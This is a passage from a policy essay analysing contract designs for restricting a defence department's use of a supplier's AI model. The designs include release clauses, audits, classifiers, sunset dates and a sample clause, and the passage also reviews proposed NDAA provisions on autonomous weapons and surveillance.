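A contract can also let the buyer do X if it pays a price that both sides fixed in advance. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied a similar device in trade agreements. Governments promise to keep tariffs low, but they can't predict when a domestic industry will press so hard for protection that breaking the promise becomes worthwhile. An escape clause lets a government raise a tariff temporarily, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner found that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting, provided that the penalty is large enough to discourage routine use.

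The buyer in the running example has a 4.9% chance of wanting X over five years, and going without it would then cost an average of $800 million. Suppose that average comes from ten equally likely situations. Two are emergencies in which going without X would cost $3.8 billion each. In the other eight, X is only convenient, and going without it would cost $50 million each. If the exit costs $10 million, the buyer pays in all ten situations and the ban prevents nothing. If it costs $5 billion, the buyer never pays. At $100 million, the buyer pays in the two emergencies and goes without X in the other eight situations, so the promise has an expected cost of about $2.9 million.

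A fixed price also prevents hold-up, because the supplier cannot raise it in the middle of a war. But officials spend public money, so a fee may trouble them less than signing a report for Congress. A price can look like permission, too. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, found that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late.

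### Sunset dates

A ban with a *sunset date* expires unless the parties renew it. This limits how far ahead the buyer has to predict its needs, but a one-year flat ban is still as bad a bargain as a five-year one. The buyer's gain of $20 million over five years is $4 million a year, while a 1% yearly chance of losing $800 million costs it $8 million a year on average.

A sunset date helps if the buyer is more likely to need X later. If the chance of needing it were 0.1% in each of the first two years, a two-year ban would cost $1.6 million and bring in $8 million. Autonomous warfare may fit this pattern if Dario Amodei was right about Claude's reliability. A ban on it could expire on a set date or when a later model passed an agreed test, and a ban on surveillance could expire when Congress passed a new surveillance law.

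The supplier risks having to renegotiate after it comes to depend on the buyer's money. A buyer that wants X can also wait for the ban to expire.

### Named exceptions

A ban can list the uses it does not cover, as Anthropic said its drafts did for missile defence "and similar uses". A listed exception applies immediately, without a phone call or a signature, and a supplier that never objected to the use gives up almost nothing by listing it.

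Emil Michael complained that nobody can list every use in advance. A list can be worse than none, because lawyers may read it as complete and conclude that the contract forbids any use it leaves out. Adding "and similar uses" reduces that risk but can lead to disputes over which uses are similar.

The parties could partly solve this by describing the threat instead of the weapon. An exception for "anything already flying towards American forces" would cover missiles that nobody has invented yet. It would not cover a new kind of attack that did not involve flying, so the contract would also need a release clause.

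### No-precedent clauses

Employers and unions sometimes settle a grievance on the understanding that neither side will cite the settlement in a later case. The buyer and supplier in an AI contract could similarly keep the wording confidential and agree not to mention it in other negotiations, which should make other suppliers less likely to get the same promise.

Such secrets are hard to keep. The Intercept's lawsuit exposed parts of the department's AI agreements, and staff move between AI companies. After a public quarrel like the one in February 2026, every other supplier would guess roughly what Anthropic had won.

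Confidentiality also deprives the supplier of public pressure, which is one of its best means of enforcement and helped to change OpenAI's wording. The parties could reduce this loss by giving the full text to the defence committees in Congress, which could object without publishing it.

Basing an exception on a specific fact may do more than secrecy to keep other suppliers from demanding the same one. If the department banned the use of Claude in autonomous warfare because Claude had failed a reliability test, a supplier whose model had passed could not demand the same ban on that ground.

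### Defined terms and quick rulings

The buyer and supplier can reduce disputes by replacing a phrase like "mass surveillance" with something people can count, such as tracking more than 100 people in a month without a court order. For cases that remain unclear, they can agree on a neutral person who rules quickly.

The British construction industry has used quick rulings since 1998. Either side of most building contracts can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both sides must follow the decision unless a court or arbitrator later overturns it, so work can continue during any further legal dispute. A military version would need an adjudicator with a security clearance, perhaps a retired judge from a list both sides had approved. It would also need a rule for what happens before the adjudicator decides. The contract could let a disputed defensive operation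 continue but pause a disputed search of Americans' data, because the department can usually run a search later.

Precise terms leave gaps. If a contract limits each search to 100 people, the supplier cannot object to a search of 99, and an analyst may split one large search into several small ones. Neutral adjudication also takes the final decision away from the department, which may object on democratic grounds even if the adjudicator is a retired American judge.

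### Audits by people with clearances

An outside auditor can tell the supplier whether the buyer is keeping its promise, while revealing much less than if the supplier read the prompts itself. Some records an auditor could use already exist. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

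These scores could make an audit much more effective. Suppose 20 of a year's 10,000 tasks break the ban. An auditor who reads 200 tasks at random has about a 33% chance of finding at least one. If the scores place all 20 among the 500 riskiest tasks, an auditor who reads 200 of those at random is almost certain to find at least one.

Real scores would miss some forbidden tasks, and a department that wanted to hide X could use a system that keeps no logs. The auditor also might not be independent, because the department would grant the clearance and might pay the fee. An inspector general, the government's own auditor, has legal protections, but the president can fire one, as President Trump did with the department's in January 2025.

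### A choice of contracts

The supplier can offer two contracts at different prices and learn from the buyer's choice. Insurers do something similar. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed that customers who expect few accidents may choose cheap policies with limited cover, while riskier customers pay more for full cover.

Suppose an AI supplier sells a contract with a ban on X at its normal price and one without the ban for $300 million more. A buyer that would lose only $15 million from the ban accepts the ban. A buyer with a 90% chance of wanting X would lose about $720 million, so it pays the extra $300 million, which shows that it will probably want X. If X would cost the supplier $300 million, the supplier's expected loss from that buyer is $270 million, which the higher price covers.

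The method fails if a buyer with a hidden plan can choose the cheap contract and cheat, so the supplier still needs an audit. It also fails if a rival offers unrestricted use at the normal price. The public would suffer most of the harm but receives none of the $300 million. A supplier that considers mass surveillance wrong may not want to sell it at any price.

### Technical limits

The government itself uses technical limits when it is the supplier. Under the draft defence law, the Navy could give three retired F-14D fighters to a space museum's commission in Huntsville, Alabama. The aircraft would be unable to launch weapons. The museum could not pass them on without the Navy secretary's approval, and they would return to the government if the museum broke the conditions.

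It is harder to remove an AI model's ability to do forbidden tasks, because permitted tasks require the same abilities. Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to behave safely, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and sets a usage policy. With Claude Gov, it had to rely mainly on training and the contract.

OpenAI has kept more control, according to its own account of its agreement with the department. Its arrangement has three parts:

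- OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, meaning in data centres and not on a drone or missile. A drone that had lost its radio link could not ask the model whom to attack. But the department could still connect a model in a data centre to drones with a working link.
- OpenAI runs *classifiers*, which are programs that read requests or answers and look for forbidden uses. It can update them as it learns about new problems.
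- OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. They can examine cases that their colleagues may not see, although secrecy rules would limit what they could tell the company's leaders.

Classifiers are weakest when forbidden uses are rare. Suppose 10 of a year's 10,000 tasks are forbidden, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the permitted tasks. It flags 9 forbidden tasks and about 100 permitted ones, so about 11 in 12 flags are false alarms. If the classifier blocks what it flags, each false alarm could delay an operation. The classifier also cannot easily tell whether a request is legal. "List the phones near this building" might come from a team rescuing hostages or from an official who wants the names of protesters.

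#### The risk in a supplier's switch

The department's main objection to technical enforcement is that a switch controlled by the supplier is itself a military risk. A link may fail in battle, a hacker may take over the controls, or an enemy may learn which words cause the model to refuse. The company's managers could also use the switch to influence policy.

This objection seems to apply more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's, which included no such switch. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, or negotiated limits on what the classifiers can do. Classifiers that can block requests are hard to reconcile with NSPM-11's rule that no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system, but classifiers that only report requests are closer to an audit.

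One answer is to give the override to the buyer. Many hospitals let doctors open a restricted patient record in an emergency by pressing a "break the glass" button, which records who did it for later review. An officer could override an AI model's safeguard in the same way. The decision would take seconds, and an auditor would receive a record that the officer could not delete. The supplier could no longer stop X but would find out that it had happened.

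A buyer gives up less by promising not to use an AI model in a certain way if it has a good substitute. Another answer is therefore to keep models replaceable, as Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memo ordered. The U.S. Senate draft has sections on competition in AI buying and on alternative models for the department's generative AI platform.

Replaceable models help the buyer much more than the public. If the replacement model has no restriction, the first supplier keeps its own product out of X, but X still happens.

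### Comparing the designs

| Design | Lost option | Precedent | Disputes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release clause | Large cut if the release is fast | Makes each copy cheaper | May add arguments over what is an emergency | Officials sign findings routinely |
| Priced exit | Limits the loss to the price | Makes each copy cheaper | Little effect | The price is too low or looks like permission |
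| Sunset date | Cut if the need is likely to come late | Copies may expire too | Little effect | The buyer waits |
| Named exceptions | Removes the listed uses | Makes each copy cheaper | More if the list is vague | Nobody listed the use that matters |
| No-precedent clause | No effect | Cut while the text stays secret | No effect | The text leaks |
| Defined terms and quick ruling | Little effect | Little effect | Large cut | People exploit the gaps |
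| Cleared audit | No effect | No effect | Fewer objections based on guesswork | The buyer uses a system without logs |
| Choice of contracts | The buyer can pay to keep the option | Others can ask for the same choice | No effect | A dishonest buyer picks the ban and cheats |
| Technical limit with override | Small if the override is instant | Little effect | False alarms add some | Nobody reviews the overrides |
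| Replaceable models | Large cut | Large cut | Little effect | X moves to another model |

### The running example completed

The buyer in the running example refuses a flat ban because it would cost more than the $20 million the buyer gains by signing. The ban costs $39 million in one contract. If each of the buyer's seven other suppliers has an 80% chance of obtaining the same ban, the cost rises to about $259 million, plus $25 million for disputes.

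Now suppose the two sides combine three designs. A release clause works in nine emergencies out of ten and cuts the lost option in one contract to about $3.9 million. A no-precedent clause lowers the chance of copying from 0.8 to 0.3. Defined terms and quick rulings reduce disputes to a tenth, or $2.5 million. In millions of dollars, the total is

$$3.92 \times (1 + 7 \times 0.3) + 2.5 \approx 12.2 + 2.5 = 14.7$$

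This is below 20, so the buyer signs, although its plans for X have not changed.

With the other assumptions unchanged, the buyer will still sign if the chance of copying rises to 0.49, or if the new terms cut disputes only to 30% of their old level. The buyer's decision is more sensitive to the release clause, which must work in at least 86% of cases. If it works in only 80%, the total is about $27 million and the buyer refuses.

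A clause that works 90% of the time is still not enough if it fails in the emergencies that matter most. In the earlier case where the supplier never answered in time for sudden attacks, the promise cost $26 million in a single contract. Across eight contracts, with disputes, it would cost about $83 million. The deal is therefore most likely to fail because it assumes that a release comes as reliably in a sudden emergency as in a slow one.

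The total also includes disputes from only one contract. If each copied clause led to another $2.5 million of disputes, the total would be $19.9 million, and the buyer would have almost no reason to sign.

### What is left for the supplier

The supplier loses $300 million if the buyer does X, so it expects to lose about $15 million without a ban. If it lifts the ban in nine cases out of ten, it still expects to lose about $13 million. The release clause that makes the promise cheap for the buyer leaves the supplier with only a tenth of the promise's value.

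If the buyer can release itself from the clause whenever it likes, the supplier gets only a signed statement of the buyer's intention.

The supplier does better if the release depends on how serious the need is. With the $100 million exit price, the buyer does X in two situations out of ten, so the supplier's expected loss falls to about $3 million. The buyer also does slightly better than with the nine-in-ten release, since the promise costs it $2.9 million instead of $3.9 million. Both sides gain because the ban now stops the uses worth least to the buyer.

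A release that officials grant themselves can achieve the same result if the process is unpleasant enough to deter them from signing a false finding, but not so unpleasant that they hesitate when a missile is coming. Notice to Congress, an audit and the official's own name on the document might be enough, though nobody has measured this. Even then, the arrangement suits weapons better than surveillance. A supplier may be glad to see its model stop a missile, but in a real emergency it might still be uncomfortable with the model's use on a database of millions of Americans.

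### A law that binds every supplier

Congress could settle the matter with a law that bound the department whichever model it used, and bound later officials too. A law would also remove most of the precedent effect, because no supplier would have won a concession that others could ask for. Michael would have little basis for calling it undemocratic. Contracts that allow "all lawful uses" would automatically exclude any use the law prohibited.

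A law has its own drawbacks. Congress is slow, and it cannot easily write rules for the weaknesses of one version of one model. In secret programmes, government lawyers would still do most of the interpreting. A supplier that wanted a stricter limit than Congress set would still need a contract.

The most likely vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that authorises the department's spending and sets many of its rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included limits on AI in its draft for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The department would have to record how the weapon chose its targets and keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would turn the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law.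 It would ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use in choosing nuclear targets.

This is much looser than Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its central test, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from the existing directive. The main benefit would be to prevent the department from dropping the test by rewriting its own policy.

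Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Unless it had wide exceptions, this ban would be stricter than OpenAI's ban on "intentional" surveillance. But the Arms Control Association found the draft's protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills, so its effect would depend on the definitions and exceptions.

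The House bill would instead require guidelines for AI systems that recommend or "materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This covers software that suggests targets to a human, which a ban on autonomous weapons might miss. However, the department would write the guidelines itself.

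The AI provisions still appear to be proposals in early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on June 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked it in July over the war with Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). The House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, with a plan to attach disputed rules on voter identification. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no compromise text.

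The AI provisions do not seem to have caused the delay. Most of the Senate language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a separate bipartisan bill in October that would require new reports from large AI contractors and offer them voluntary guidance. That bill would mainly increase oversight of the suppliers, whereas Anthropic wanted limits on the department.

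### A sample clause

Until Congress acts, a supplier and the department could sign something like this:

> The Department shall not use the Model (a) to track or profile more than 100 people in the United States, or U.S. citizens abroad, in any 30-day period without a court order, or (b) to select and engage human targets unless a person approves each engagement. Limit (b) does not apply to defence against incoming weapons or uncrewed vehicles. The Deputy Secretary may suspend either limit for 30 days by signing a finding of urgent military need that states the reasons. The Department shall send each finding to the cleared Auditor and the congressional defence committees within three days. The Auditor shall decide disputes within 14 days.

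The phrase "select and engage" follows a bill before the U.S. Congress, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can do both without further intervention once someone has activated it. The clause gives the supplier no veto, so the supplier has to trust the auditor and Congress.

Suppose an official asks the model to combine purchased location and browsing records on two million Texans and list those who attended a protest. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, a government lawyer could approve this if the purchase was legal. Limit (a) forbids it because the request covers more than 100 people without a court order. The deputy secretary could suspend the limit, but would have to describe identifying the protesters as an urgent military need and tell Congress within three days.

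However, the clause does not stop the deputy secretary from signing a new finding every month. A supplier should ask that any suspension of limit (a) beyond 30 days require approval from a court or the auditor, since few surveillance programmes depend on an answer within minutes.

The earlier case, in which an analyst's search takes in 300 American tourists' phones, is harder. The clause forbids tracking those phones, even by accident. But the analyst may not know which phones are American until the model has examined them, and the auditor would have to decide whether that examination counts as tracking. The definition makes such disputes rarer but does not end them. It also allows an analyst to track 100 people a month, or 1,200 a year.

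If hypersonic missiles were 90 seconds away, the department could use the model to shoot them down without calling anyone, because a missile is not a human target and the exception covers incoming weapons anyway. It could also have built and tested the system years earlier, since the clause restricts only selecting and engaging human targets. The same is true of defence against a swarm of drones.

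If the department wants the model to strike the crew that launched the missiles, a person has to approve the attack. The deputy secretary could suspend limit (b) as soon as a crisis began, before anyone had fired. A crewed bomber is a harder case because it is not an uncrewed vehicle, and the two sides might disagree about whether it is an "incoming weapon". The auditor's 14 days would be too long to wait with a bomber overhead, so the contract should either name crewed aircraft in the exception or leave the decision to fire on them to a person.
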